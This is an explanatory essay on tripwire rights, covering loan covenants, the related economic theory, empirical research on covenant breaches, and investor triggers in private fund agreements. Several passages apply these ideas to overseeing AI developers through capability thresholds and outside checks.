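# Tripwire-Based Information and Intervention Rights over AI Developers

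## What a tripwire right is and why overseers ask for one

A manufacturer owes a bank 300 million dollars and earns 100 million a year. The loan contract requires the company to keep its debt at or below four times its yearly earnings. While the ratio is three, the bank collects interest and has no say in how the company runs its factories. If earnings fall to 70 million, the same debt is about 4.3 times earnings, and the bank may stop lending, demand all its money back at once and seize the property that secures the loan.

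A tripwire right is a right to information, audit or intervention that can be used only when a stated indicator crosses a stated threshold. Lenders get such rights through contract terms called financial covenants. Griffin, Nini and Smith (2019) note in *Losing Control?* that these covenants are also called "tripwires", because control passes to the lender only when a financial ratio crosses the line in the contract. Investors in private funds also hold tripwire rights, the US government has held them over weak banks, and AI companies, their investors and legislators have recently begun to write them for AI.

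Any right of this sort has six parts, which are easiest to see in the loan.

- The indicator is the quantity or event that somebody watches. Here it is debt divided by earnings, and lenders usually count earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA), a rough proxy for the cash a business produces.
- The threshold is the level at which the holder gains the right: four, in this contract.
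- Somebody has to measure the indicator and report it. In the loan the borrower does both, from its own accounts, so the party under oversight also reads the gauge.
- Crossing the threshold activates a particular right, and contracts differ a good deal here. The bank above can recall the whole loan. A milder contract might entitle it only to extra accounts.
- Someone in particular may use the right. One bank can decide alone, whereas a group of thirty lenders has to agree first.
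- The right ends somehow. The borrower may cure the breach, which means putting it right, for instance by paying down debt. The lender may grant a waiver, a decision not to use the right this time. Or the right expires, as this one does when the borrower repays the loan.

Setting the threshold means trading off false alarms against missed alarms. A tight threshold will sometimes give the bank its powers over a borrower with nothing seriously wrong, and a loose one can let a borrower slide into distress while the bank still has no right to act. Griffin and colleagues model the choice as minimizing the expected cost of both errors. In their model, the best threshold gets tighter as distress becomes more likely and looser as false alarms become more costly relative to missed ones. An indicator that better separates healthy borrowers from failing ones reduces both errors, so a good indicator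 can help more than a strict threshold.

Rights also differ in how much they let the holder do. An information right entitles the holder to specified facts or documents, such as quarterly accounts. An audit right lets the holder, or an independent party it sends, inspect records, systems or people instead of relying on the company's word. An intervention right lets the holder change what the company does, for example by blocking a decision, appointing directors or removing managers.

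Any of these can be permanent or conditional. The bank's claim to quarterly accounts is permanent for the life of the loan, while its power to recall the money is conditional. The distinction is not always clear. Hart (2001), in *Financial Contracting*, roughly summarizes control of a company as belonging to shareholders while it is solvent and to creditors once it defaults. On that view, even an owner's control is conditional. Conditional rights also tend to depend on permanent ones. If the manufacturer could stop sending accounts, the bank would not learn that the ratio had passed four.

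Overseers ask for tripwires because constant monitoring takes resources and interference can do harm. Managers know far more about their business than any outsider does, and closing that gap takes auditors, time and the managers' own attention. Standing control can also discourage good ideas. Hart describes someone deciding whether to put effort into improving a project. If somebody else controls the project, that person needs permission to use an idea and may have to share the gains, so they have less reason to look for ideas than if they controlled it themselves. Tripwire rights draw partly on two economic theories, one about the burden of inspection and the other about the harm from misplaced control.

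### Inspecting only after bad news

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, tried to explain why closely held firms issue bonds that pay a fixed sum however well the firm does, even though theory at the time suggested that payments should vary with results. In the model, a firm and an investor sign a contract before either knows how the firm's project will turn out. The firm later sees the result for free, but the investor sees it only if there is an inspection, which costs something and never errs. The contract specifies which results call for an inspection and what the firm pays in each case.

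If the payment differed among results that call for no inspection, the firm would always report the one with the smallest payment, so they must all carry the same fixed payment. For an inspected result, the firm must pay less than that fixed sum, including the cost of the inspection, or it would never report it. Townsend proves that, under fairly general conditions, the results to inspect are those below some cut-off. The resulting contract is a bond, under which the firm either pays the agreed sum or declares default and opens its books to inspection.

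Gale and Hellwig (1985), in *Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts*, likewise found that the standard debt contract is optimal in a simple model of borrowing and lending. Under that contract, the lender takes everything the firm has if the firm cannot make its fixed payment. Goldstein explains in *Financial Contracting*, a set of Wharton School lecture notes, that when a lender recovers more from failing firms, it needs a smaller fixed payment from every firm, so fewer firms fail to pay.

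Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lender has lent to 100 firms, 10 of which are in trouble, and that each inspection costs the lender 2. Inspecting every firm costs 200, while inspecting only the 10 that report trouble costs 20. Suppose also that a healthy firm has 80, a troubled firm has 30, and each owes 50. A healthy firm might claim to be in trouble in the hope of paying only 30, but the claim triggers an inspection and the lender takes all 80. A troubled firm gains nothing by claiming to be healthy, because it would then owe 50 and has only 30. In Townsend's model, inspections therefore guard against false reports of trouble, and the fixed payment guards against false reports of good health.

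Many tripwire rights are not backed by such a payment. The manufacturer's covenant is meant to trip well before the company runs out of cash, so a company that misstated its ratio could go on paying interest for months. Without the fixed payment in the example, a troubled firm can report good health without penalty. The lender then inspects nobody, spends nothing and misses all 10 troubled firms. To restore honesty, it has to check some of the good reports too and punish the false ones. Suppose hiding trouble is worth 5 to a firm and exposure costs it 60. Checking one good report in ten at random is then enough, since the expected penalty of 6 exceeds the gain. This adds 9 inspections and brings the total bill to 38. If exposure costs the firm only 10, the lender must check more than half of the good reports, at least 46 of the 90, and the bill rises to 112. Inspecting only after bad news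 is therefore a cheap way to find trouble only when something else deters false good reports.

Random inspection can also lower the cost of checking bad reports. In the version with the fixed payment, the lender could inspect a random half of the firms that plead trouble. A healthy firm that lies would keep 50 if it escapes inspection and nothing if it is inspected, an average of 25, while honesty would leave it 30. It would still tell the truth, and the lender would spend 10 instead of 20. Townsend used a similar example, with only two possible results, to show that random checks can beat certain ones. Townsend treated this as a major criticism of the scheme behind the paper's main result, since the simple bond may no longer be the best contract when checks can be random. Townsend also observed that random checks were already common. Government agencies varied the timing of bank audits,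 and the US tax authority reportedly chose some of its audits by lot.

A harder problem is whether the overseer will really inspect. The theory assumes that the lender must inspect after every bad report, but Goldstein points out that the lender may settle instead if the parties can renegotiate. Suppose a healthy firm that owes 50 claims to have only 30 and offers 29 to avoid inspection. A lender that believes the claim expects to recover only 28 by inspecting, because the inspection costs 2, so it accepts the 29. Once firms expect this, honest reporting breaks down. The lecture notes *Financial Contracts and the Theory of Debt* make the same point more formally, that debt minimises the cost of monitoring but is not efficient after the event. When firms report honestly, an inspection only confirms what the lender already believes, yet the prospect of inspection keeps them honest. Each waiver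 can therefore be sensible on its own, but repeated waivers can weaken the right.

### Passing control only in some circumstances

Inspection shows an overseer what has happened, but it does not settle who should decide what to do next. *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992) addresses this second question. It models an entrepreneur who has no money and cares about both profit and personal rewards, such as reputation or the satisfaction of running the project, and an investor who has money and cares only about profit. The two cannot write a contract covering every future decision, so they have to agree on who will make the decisions it leaves open.

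In Hart's example, a founder owns 10 percent of a project, an investor owns the rest, and the founder would get 100 dollars' worth of personal benefit from keeping it going. If continuing would lose 200 dollars, the two parties together would be better off closing the project. The investor would close it, but the founder, who bears only 20 dollars of the loss, would carry on. If continuing would lose only 80 dollars, the project should continue because the founder's benefit outweighs the loss, but the investor would close it to save 72 dollars. Neither party makes the right decision in both cases.

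Bargaining solves only part of this problem. If the founder has control and the loss is 200, the investor can pay the founder to stop, and any sum between 80 and 180 leaves both better off. But the investor is then paying to avoid a loss on its own investment. An investor who expects to make enough of these payments may doubt it will recover its outlay and decline to fund the project. If instead the investor has control and the loss is 80, the founder would need to offer at least 72 dollars in cash, but has none.

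Aghion and Bolton propose contingent control. The investor decides when pursuing only money comes close to the best joint outcome, the founder decides otherwise, and the parties set the dividing line so that the investor expects to break even. Courts often can't verify which circumstances hold, so the contract has to rely on a measurable signal, and a poor signal gives control to the wrong party. Goldstein notes that the result can come very close to the ideal if the signal closely tracks the true state.

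Hart's model is consistent with the investor taking over in bad times but does not require it, though people often sum up the theory that way. Real contracts do follow this pattern. Hart describes a study by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg of 213 investments that venture capital firms made in 119 young companies. In some of them, investors gained control of the board or of the votes if earnings or net worth fell below a set level, and investors took full control when a company did poorly. But a start-up might also succeed so well that it outgrows its founder, and the investor should then take over in good times. Hart guesses that contracts seldom provide for this because founders would not work hard for a success that cost them their jobs, and might even doctor the accounts to make a good year look bad.

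There are other reasons to be cautious about the model. Vauhkonen (2002), in *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, showed that the model's main result on contingent control holds only under an additional condition. Bolton (2014), in *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*, concedes that private benefits are a somewhat vague notion and that the model is still too abstract for practitioners to use as a working tool. In the first draft of the model, which had no private benefits, the founder was more optimistic than the financier and gave up control where their opinions differed least. Bolton and Aghion changed this because colleagues would not accept two unorthodox assumptions in one paper. The first draft may fit disputes over AI better, since developers and their overseers often disagree sincerely about how dangerous a system is.

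### Who oversees an AI developer

Several groups could hold tripwire rights over a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Shareholders own the company's shares and normally elect its directors, who form the board. The board makes the largest decisions and can replace the chief executive. Some AI developers, including Anthropic, are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. Investors include shareholders and anyone who lends to the company or pays now for shares later, often with rights written into a separate contract. Regulators get their powers from statute and don't need the company's consent. Evaluators are outside specialists who test AI models for dangerous abilities. They mostly work with the company's consent, and can report a problem but can't order the company to fix it.

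Both theories need adjusting before they fit such a company. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. A developer that tests its own model and reports that it falls below this threshold owes no fixed payment that would expose a false or careless report. Somebody therefore has to check its good news as well, as with the troubled firm in the example without the payment. Aghion and Bolton's reasoning counts only the gains and losses of the founder and the investor. If the harm from an AI system would fall mainly on third parties, giving an investor control in a bad state could replace one party that wants to press ahead with another. That is a reason to give some of these rights to people with no financial stake in the company, although they may also know less about it and have less money to spend on finding out.

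## Loan covenants and what happens when borrowers breach them

Economists know more about tripwire rights in lending than in any other field, in large part because of a US disclosure rule. A listed company that has breached a covenant and not yet cured the breach must report it in the notes to its accounts. If the lender has granted a waiver, the company must state how much it owes and how long the waiver lasts. Researchers have searched these filings, found thousands of breaches and tracked what the companies did afterwards.

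### From the quarterly report to the waiver

Some loan covenants require the borrower to do something, such as buy insurance, and others restrict actions such as paying dividends. The tripwires are the financial covenants, such as the manufacturer's debt limit. In *Control Rights and Capital Structure*, Roberts and Sufi (2009) examined 3,603 loan agreements and found at least one financial covenant in almost 97 percent of them. Coverage ratios, which compare earnings with interest and similar payments, appeared in 74 percent, limits on debt relative to cash flow in 58 percent, and minimum levels of net worth (what the company owns minus what it owes) in 45 percent.

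The borrower usually sends its lender a report each quarter showing whether it has kept within the limits, and it must notify the lender immediately if it has not. A breach is an event of default even if the borrower has made every payment on time, which is why lenders call it a technical default. The lender rarely uses the powers this gives it. According to Griffin and colleagues, it typically examines the borrower's finances more closely and then negotiates. The borrower needs a waiver, usually for a fixed period, and the lender can ask for something in return, such as a higher interest rate, a smaller credit line or early repayment of part of the loan.

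Lenders sometimes waive a breach without asking for anything in return. Griffin and colleagues' 2019 draft gives the example of SRI/Surgical Express, which had to keep a coverage ratio of at least 2.50 but reported 2.42 after a loss in the first quarter of 2006. Its two lenders waived the breach, amended the covenant for the rest of the year and left every other term unchanged. Ignite Restaurant Group had a harder time, and its managers and lenders discussed options including closing weak restaurants, selling non-core assets, cutting staff and opening no new sites, according to its 2016 annual filing, cited in *Creditor Control Rights and Resource Allocation within Firms* (Ersahin, Irani and Le, 2019).

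The right to recall the loan is therefore valuable mainly for bargaining. In *Explaining Debt Covenant Amendments*, Luneva (2025) fitted a model to US loan data to explain why lenders and borrowers rewrite covenants so often. The estimates suggest they do so because the original contracts leave a great deal unsettled, the information that arrives after signing is highly revealing, and amendments cost comparatively little. On this account, a covenant mostly determines when the two sides will renegotiate and which will have more bargaining power.

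### Maintenance covenants and incurrence covenants

The covenants described so far are maintenance covenants, which the borrower must satisfy at every test, normally once a quarter. Leveraged loans, which are loans to heavily indebted companies, now mostly use incurrence covenants, which apply only when the borrower wants to take an action listed in the contract.

*High-Yield Debt Covenants and Their Real Effects* (Bräuning, Ivashina and Ozdagli, 2023) gives the example of two identical companies whose loans both cap debt at five times EBITDA, one through a maintenance covenant and the other through an incurrence covenant. If earnings collapse and the ratio at both companies reaches six, the company with the maintenance covenant is in default, and its lender can demand new terms. The company with the incurrence covenant is still in compliance, as long as it does not pay money out to shareholders,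 buy another business or take any other restricted step until the ratio is back under the cap.

Incurrence covenants seem attractive mainly because they work without anyone having to make a decision. By the end of 2019, non-bank institutions were taking about 86 percent of a typical leveraged loan. The initial group of institutional lenders averaged 32 for loans below 500 million dollars and 68 for larger ones. Getting 68 lenders with different interests to agree on a waiver would be slow, and a failure to agree could push a viable company into liquidation. The drawback is that whoever drafts an incurrence covenant has to guess, years ahead, which actions will do harm, whereas the holder of a maintenance covenant can look at the company's current state and ask for whatever seems necessary.

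### What changes after a breach

Companies that breach covenants are mostly doing worse than others, so they might cut spending whether or not a lender pressured them. Chava and Roberts (2008), in *How Does Financing Impact Investment?*, dealt with this by comparing companies just above and just below a covenant's threshold. If a contract requires net worth of 1 billion dollars, a company with 0.95 billion and one with 1.05 billion are much alike, but only the first has given its lender the right to recall the loan. They applied this method, called a regression discontinuity design, to loans made between 1994 and 2005. They looked only at covenants on net worth and on the current ratio (short-term assets divided by short-term debts), because the definitions of those two are much the same from one contract to another.

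After a breach, a company's quarterly capital spending fell by about 1 percent of its capital, a 13 percent drop from the earlier level. The drop was nearly as large among the companies closest to the covenant limit as in the whole sample, which makes it hard to attribute to poor business prospects alone.

The size of the drop varied widely. Investment fell by 1.7 percent of capital at companies that had never dealt with their lender before, and by 0.2 percent at those that breached with a long-time lender. It fell by 2.3 percent where there was a single lender and by 0.3 percent where there was a large group. Companies with plenty of cash cut back by 2.1 percent and those with little cash by 0.2 percent. The cash comparison fits the idea that lenders were restraining managers who had money to waste. If the companies had been running out of money, those with little cash should have cut more.

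Companies also borrow less after a breach. Roberts and Sufi found that more than a quarter of listed US companies breached a covenant at some point between 1996 and 2005. In the year before a breach, the average company added debt worth 0.8 percent of its assets each quarter. Two quarters after the breach, it was reducing its debt by 0.25 percent of assets a quarter, and borrowing stayed low for more than two years.

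Roberts and Sufi also read a random sample of the filings, in which one company in three said explicitly that its lender had cut the credit line, raised the interest rate or demanded more collateral. Even so, only 4 percent left their lender within two quarters, presumably because nobody else would offer better terms. Borrowing also fell much more at companies without a credit rating, which have fewer other sources of funding. A lender's power after a breach thus depends heavily on how easily the borrower can find money elsewhere. An investor who hoped to discipline an AI developer by withholding funds would face the same limit if other investors were eager to fund it.

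Covenant breaches also affect senior managers. *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (Nini, Smith and Sufi, 2012) finds that between 10 and 20 percent of all listed US companies outside finance reported being in breach in their filings in any given year from 1996 to 2008. Afterwards, these companies made fewer acquisitions, paid less to shareholders and were more likely to change their chief executive. An earlier version of the paper (2009) also reported more restructurings and more hiring of turnaround specialists. Tighter restrictions in the amended loan contracts can account for some of the spending cuts. Nini and colleagues attribute the changes in management to informal influence, so lenders seem to have power beyond their contractual rights.

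Operating results and share prices then improved, and Nini and colleagues conclude that the lenders' actions made the average company in breach more valuable. This improvement is harder to interpret than the drop in investment at the covenant threshold, because a company in breach is often near a low point and might have recovered somewhat anyway. Using a narrower sample, Beneish and Press estimated in 1993 that a breach costs shareholders between 1.2 and 2 percent of the market value of their shares.

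Ersahin and colleagues show where a gain could come from, using confidential US Census Bureau records on workplaces between 1996 and 2009. Employment at companies in breach fell by 4 percentage points relative to similar companies that were not. The fall was 9.3 points at workplaces outside the company's main industry and 10.7 points at unproductive workplaces. Companies also cut back sites near the chief executive's childhood home, which earlier research had found to receive more resources than they deserved. This pattern appeared only where the company's main lender had experience lending in its industry. Other lenders gained the same contractual powers after a breach but seem to have achieved much less with them.

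### Steering around the line

Breaches cause managers enough trouble to be worth avoiding, and borrowers measure their own financial ratios. Dichev and Skinner (2002), in *Large–Sample Evidence on the Debt Covenant Hypothesis*, looked for signs of avoidance in a database of private loan agreements. They found that lenders set covenants tightly and use them as "trip wires", and that breaches were fairly common and did not necessarily mean distress. They also measured each borrower's slack, the distance between its actual ratio and the limit. Unusually few companies were narrowly in breach, whereas a histogram of slack should pass smoothly through zero if managers were not trying to avoid breaches.

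Bordeman and Demerjian (2022), in *Do Borrowers Intentionally Avoid Covenant Violations?*, repeated the study and extended it to 2019. The gap mostly remained when they changed how they measured slack and tested for a jump, though the result was sensitive to the width of the histogram's bars. They did not find support for a gap in debt-to-EBITDA, the most common single covenant.

A gap of this kind does not prove that anyone manipulated the accounts. A company can avoid a breach by paying off debt or postponing a new factory, which is roughly what its lender would want. It can also book revenue early or delay recording a loss, and the histogram would look the same. *The Effect of Technical Default Cost on Discretionary Accounting Decisions* argues that managers know privately how much a default would cost them and choose their accounting accordingly before it happens.

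Other evidence limits how much manipulation can explain. Chava and Roberts found the same fall in investment after controlling for abnormal accruals, accounting entries that shift profit between periods and are a common sign of manipulation. Griffin and colleagues checked whether companies had become better at avoiding breaches over two decades and found no increase in the number bunched near their limits. It is fairly clear that some borrowers act to avoid breaches, but less clear how many do so by manipulating their accounts, and it is doubtful that the practice has grown.

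EBITDA has no official accounting definition, so each loan contract defines it, and borrowers may negotiate a favorable definition before the loan begins. They have pressed for "add-backs", clauses that can let them count savings they expect but have not yet made. A company with a generous enough definition has little need to manipulate its figures, and an outsider who looks only at the threshold will think the covenant stricter than it is. Managers of private funds have a related freedom, since they often value their own holdings.

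### The cost of false and missed alarms

A lender has to set a covenant threshold even though the indicator is imperfect. In an invented example, 10 of 100 borrowers are heading for distress. A tight threshold flags 9 of them and 27 healthy companies, while a loose one flags 5 of them and 3 healthy companies. Each false alarm costs 1 unit, for the time that lawyers, accountants and managers spend on a breach that turns out not to matter.

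| | Tight line | Loose line |
|---|---|---|
| Troubled borrowers caught | 9 | 5 |
| Troubled borrowers missed | 1 | 5 |
| Healthy borrowers flagged | 27 | 3 |
| Total cost if each missed alarm costs 20 | 27 + 20 = 47 | 3 + 100 = 103 |
| Total cost if each missed alarm costs 5 | 27 + 5 = 32 | 3 + 25 = 28 |

The two lines cost the same when a missed alarm costs 6. When a missed alarm costs more than that, the tight line is cheaper, even though three out of four of its alarms are false. Counting false alarms is therefore not enough to judge whether a tripwire is too tight.

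A tight line is also harder to justify when trouble is rare. If only 2 borrowers in 100 were heading for distress, and each line caught the same share of troubled borrowers and flagged the same share of healthy ones as before, the tight line would flag about 29 healthy companies to catch roughly one more troubled one. It would then be worth having only if missing a troubled borrower cost more than about 33 times as much as a false alarm.

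Griffin and colleagues write this trade-off as a formula. Let p be the share of borrowers in distress, F the share of healthy borrowers that breach and M the share of distressed borrowers that do not. If C_F and C_M are the costs of a false and a missed alarm, the expected cost per borrower is

(1 − p) × F × C_F + p × M × C_M.

Loosening the line lowers F and raises M. The best place to stop is where one more small step would add as much cost in missed alarms as it saved in false ones. At that point

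[(1 − p) / p] × (C_F / C_M) = f_D / f_H,

where f_D and f_H measure how thickly the distressed and the healthy borrowers, each taken as a group, cluster exactly at the line. The left side, which they call R, summarizes how much the parties care about false alarms relative to missed ones. A higher R means a looser line.

To apply this to real loans, they read the filings and counted a breach as a false alarm unless the lender responded by raising the interest rate, cutting the credit line, requiring repayment, or forcing the company to sell assets or raise capital. They counted a missed alarm when a company went bankrupt within a year without having reported a breach.

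Of the yearly company observations between 1997 and 2019, 2.5 percent were of distressed companies that breached a covenant, 2.9 percent were of companies that breached one without being in distress (false alarms), and 1.1 percent were of distressed companies that breached none (missed alarms). More than half of breaches were therefore false alarms, and about 30 percent of distressed companies did not breach a covenant.

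This method relies on the lender's judgment, because a lender that carelessly waives a failing company's breach makes it look like a false alarm. But the companies that got a plain waiver had less debt and more cash than the others, and on average their operations brought in money while the others' lost it. The estimate of missed alarms is less certain. In 1997–2003, covenants caught 72 percent of distressed companies by the main measure, but about 44 percent when Griffin and colleagues instead counted a company without a breach as distressed if a standard model gave it a high probability of default.

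Creditors tend to lose more when covenants don't flag a troubled company before it goes bankrupt. Among 403 bankruptcies, about half the companies had reported a breach in the preceding year. Creditors of the rest recovered 7 to 11 percentage points less of what they were owed, against an average recovery of 54 percent. This comparison cannot fully show how much an earlier warning would have saved, since companies that never breached a covenant may have failed more suddenly.

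### Why breaches became rarer

In 2001, a recession year, 18 percent of listed US companies reported a covenant breach. The figure stayed around 5 percent from 2012 to 2019, and it fell by roughly 70 percent between 1997 and 2019. Lenders had removed many covenants and loosened the rest. The average loan had about 2.75 financial covenants in the late 1990s and just over 1.5 by 2016, and the tightest remaining covenant gave borrowers about three times as much room before a breach.

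Griffin and colleagues first thought this was mostly good news. In the 2019 draft, they argued that lenders had switched to better indicators. Older covenants often used balance sheet figures such as net worth, while newer ones compared debt or interest with EBITDA, which better reflects a company's current ability to pay. The share of breaches they called "foot faults", which lenders waived without serious consequences, fell from almost two-thirds in 1997 to about one-third in 2016.

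Their 2023 version keeps part of this explanation but gives more weight to lenders' increased willingness to miss distressed companies. Between 1997–2003 and 2012–2019, the share of healthy companies that breached fell from 5.3 to 0.5 percent, while the share of distressed companies that covenants caught fell from 72 to 52 percent. Better indicators alone would have let lenders both reduce false alarms and catch more distressed companies. In the model, most of the change therefore comes from R, which rose from about 3 to about 30. With the new preferences but the old indicators, covenants would have caught only a third of distressed companies.

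Much of the shift came from a change in who was borrowing and lending. Listed companies had become larger and financially healthier, and their loans increasingly came from large, scattered groups of lenders, for whom every renegotiation is a burden. Some of the shift remains unexplained, and Griffin and colleagues suspect that low interest rates and optimistic investors after the financial crisis also contributed.

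They think the damage so far has been small. Missed alarms cost lenders an estimated 0.14 percent of the value of their loans in 2012–2019, down from 0.23 percent in 1997–2003, because far fewer companies were in distress. If a tenth of borrowers went bankrupt, as happened among riskier companies at the worst points of the last two big downturns, the cost would be about 0.75 percent. Loose tripwires seem to cause few losses when few companies are in distress, so a quiet decade is weak evidence that lenders set them correctly.

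### Cov-lite loans

The most visible sign of looser lending is the "covenant-lite" loan, which has incurrence covenants but no maintenance covenants. Such loans made up 17 percent of the leveraged loan market in 2007 and more than 86 percent by the third quarter of 2021. In 2019 Janet Yellen, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, named them as one of her concerns about falling lending standards.

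Cov-lite loans are probably not the main reason that breaches became rarer. In their 2019 draft, Griffin and colleagues found that covenants had also loosened in loans that consisted only of a revolving credit line, and that this began before the lending boom. The label "cov-lite" can also mislead, because a large loan often has several parts and usually only the part made for institutional investors is cov-lite. The banks that provide the credit line almost always keep a maintenance covenant on it. In the sample of leveraged loans that Bräuning and colleagues collected, about 40 percent of contracts contained both kinds.

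Incurrence covenants also restrain borrowers more than is commonly thought. Bräuning and colleagues read the contracts by hand and used the same design as Chava and Roberts to compare companies just on either side of the covenant threshold. A company's investment rate fell by 1.83 percentage points after it crossed an incurrence threshold, compared with 1 point after it breached a maintenance covenant in the same period. Debt fell by similar amounts in both groups, 1.64 and 1.89 percent of assets.

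The study does not establish that incurrence covenants are the stronger of the two, because different kinds of companies take out each type of loan. The study period also included the Covid-19 pandemic, but the results held when the researchers used only earlier data.

In an earlier version of their paper, Bräuning, Ivashina and Ozdagli (2022) found that the maintenance threshold is looser when a contract contains both kinds of covenant. A deteriorating company therefore first loses the freedom to pay dividends or make acquisitions, without anyone having to negotiate. If it gets worse, the banks that provide its credit line gain the right to intervene. In a working paper presented at conferences in 2025, Saunders, Steffen and Verhoff write that breaches in leveraged loans still play a central part in how the market assesses risk and trades, even though their number has fallen.

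In a purely cov-lite loan, lenders give up the discussions with the borrower that follow a breach. The contract can stop a company from paying a dividend, but it gives lenders no occasion to examine the business closely or press for a change of management, which is how experienced lenders seem to have done the most good.

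## Private fund agreements and the rights of their investors

Unlike a bank worried about a borrower, an investor in a private fund has no repayment date to wait for, and it usually cannot ask for its money back. Its protection depends on the agreement it signed before the fund bought anything.

A private equity fund buys companies, often outright, and tries to sell them at a profit some years later. A venture capital fund buys smaller stakes in young companies. Both are normally limited partnerships, in which a general partner manages the fund and limited partners supply nearly all the money. The limited partners are mostly pension funds, endowments and insurers. Each promises a fixed sum, called a commitment, at the start and pays it in stages as the manager finds investments. The manager earns a yearly fee and a share of the profits, known as carried interest.

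Most fund agreements are confidential, so the best public guide is a model agreement from the Institutional Limited Partners Association (ILPA), which represents investors. ILPA (2020) designed it for a fund that buys whole companies and put suggested figures in square brackets for the parties to negotiate. According to the accompanying summary (ILPA, 2020), about 20 lawyers who act for managers and investors drafted it. ILPA describes it as an investor-friendly starting point, so many real agreements probably have less favorable terms.

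Under the model, the manager has five years to make new investments and can get a sixth with the investors' consent. According to the cover page, investors must bear the risk "for an indefinite period of time". Because the fund invests in companies it cannot sell quickly, an investor that wants to leave has to find someone willing to take over its stake, subject to legal limits on such sales. An investor that refuses to pay an instalment and goes into default loses its vote and any seat on the fund's advisory committee. Investors who cannot leave therefore have to rely on their votes, which are proportional to the money they have committed.

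### The triggers in the model agreement

The main rights in the model are listed below. A "majority" means investors with more than half of the committed money, not counting the manager's affiliates and anyone in default.

| Right | What activates it | Vote needed | Who decides that it has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to new investment | A key person leaves, or control of the management firm changes | None to start the halt, a majority to lift it | The manager must report it, and the halt is automatic |
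| Removal for cause | Fraud, gross negligence, material breach, crime, insolvency and similar events | Majority | The investors, or a court if the parties choose that version |
| Removal without cause | The vote alone | 75 percent | Nobody has to |
| Halt to new investment by notice | The vote alone | Left blank for the parties | Nobody has to |
| Permanent end to new investment | The vote alone | 75 percent | Nobody has to |
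| Independent valuation | A request from the advisory committee | Majority of committee members | Nobody has to |

The key person clause is the closest thing in these agreements to a true tripwire. Investors choose a fund largely for the people who will run it, and ILPA (2019) argues in its guide to good practice, *ILPA Principles 3.0*, that a significant change in the team should let them reconsider. The agreement therefore names the key people, and the manager must tell every investor immediately if one of them stops giving the fund the required time for any reason, including death or retirement. The same applies if the named people lose control of the management firm or their combined share of the carried interest falls below 75 percent.

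New investment then stops without a vote. The manager can still pay expenses, repay debts and complete purchases the fund is already legally bound to make, but it needs the advisory committee's consent to call money for anything else. A majority of investors can approve a plan to deal with the departure, or waive the halt entirely or for one deal. If they do neither within 90 days, the investment period ends permanently. Investors can therefore stop new investment by doing nothing, unlike a bank, which leaves the borrower free to carry on if it ignores a covenant breach. This suits a scattered group that finds it hard to organize a vote. However, the clause applies only during the investment period, so it protects money the investors have not yet paid in and doesn't help them if the star manager leaves in year seven.

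Removal for cause depends on the model's list of "Removal Conduct" events, which covers fraud, bad faith, gross negligence, a breach of the manager's duty of care, a material breach of the agreement, serious violations of securities or corruption law, certain crimes, court or regulatory orders that stop the manager from doing its job, and insolvency. Most of these are legal conclusions that the manager is likely to dispute. A bracketed version of the clause requires a court to confirm the misconduct before the investors can vote. Without that requirement, the investors can act on their own judgment, but a manager who disagrees can sue to stay in place.

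The model also requires the manager to report its own misconduct immediately, which a dishonest manager will not do. A related clause has more force because it requires a senior finance officer of the management firm to sign a letter to every investor each year certifying, among other things, that the manager knows of no material breach of the agreement. A firm that hides a breach then has to send investors a false statement signed by an officer.

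Investors can remove the manager without cause if those holding 75 percent of the committed money agree. This right is permanent because it doesn't depend on an indicator crossing a threshold, but the 75 percent requirement makes it hard to use. An investor with 30 percent of the commitments can block such a removal, so a manager with one large and loyal investor is fairly safe even if all the others want a change.

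A manager removed for cause loses its fee and all further carried interest, while one removed without cause loses the fee but keeps carried interest on investments already made, perhaps at a reduced rate. Managers thus have good reason to fight any finding of cause. Actual contracts vary a lot. According to Preqin's *Carried interest retention following GP removal*, which draws on the data firm's records as of February 2026, more than 90 percent of private equity and real estate fund agreements in Europe and North America allow removal for cause, but only 51 percent of North American private equity funds allow it without cause. Some agreements let a manager removed for cause keep all its carried interest. Many don't specify what happens to it, so the parties have to settle the matter when relations are already bad.

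Investors can also stop new purchases without removing anyone. The model agreement leaves blank the share of votes needed for a temporary halt. ILPA's guidance recommends a simple majority to suspend the investment period and a larger one to restart it.

The advisory committee has most of the audit rights. The manager's side appoints its three to seven members, each of whom represents an investor. The committee can demand information about the fund, meet without the manager present and hire advisers at the fund's expense. The manager must tell it promptly about lawsuits and about non-routine regulatory proceedings that involve an alleged material violation of law. Deals between the fund and the manager's affiliates need the committee's approval. The committee can also ask for an independent firm to confirm or correct any valuation. The manager selects the firm, subject to the committee's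 approval. Members owe no duty to other investors and may vote solely in the interest of the institution they represent, so smaller investors without a seat depend on their interests coinciding with those of larger ones.

### Why poor returns are seldom a trigger

Unlike the financial covenants in a loan, the list of removal conduct does not cover poor results. Investors in a fund have agreed to take the risk of loss, and a careful manager can lose money in a bad market. The manager's pay already depends partly on performance, since under the model the manager earns no carried interest until investors have recovered their money plus 8 percent a year. This gives the manager little incentive once the fund is so far behind that the manager no longer expects to earn any carried interest.

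The closest thing to a performance trigger in ILPA's guidance is the clawback. A manager may have to return some of the carried interest it has already received if early deals do well and later ones do badly. ILPA recommends that fund documents define when an interim clawback applies, for example when the fund's remaining value gives investors too little cover. It also recommends a safety margin in that test, such as 125 percent, because the valuations may be wrong.

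A broader performance trigger would have to specify what to measure, what to compare it with, when to test it, how the manager can cure a breach and which right the breach activates. Each choice causes difficulties, as a hypothetical fund shows. Its investors have committed 100. The manager has called 80, paid out 16 and values the remaining holdings at 72. The payouts and holdings together are worth 88, or 1.10 times the money paid in. The cash returned so far is 0.20 times the money paid in.

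Suppose the agreement gives investors a right to intervene if the total value multiple falls below 1.0. The multiple falls below that level when the holdings are worth less than 64, about 11 percent below their current valuation. A 15 percent markdown would reduce the holdings to 61.2 and the multiple to about 0.97, which would activate the right. But the manager sets the valuation, and a manager who thinks the holdings are worth 61.2 can avoid the trigger by reporting 64, which is less than 5 percent too high. Outsiders could not easily show that such a small difference was deliberate, since the companies have no market price.

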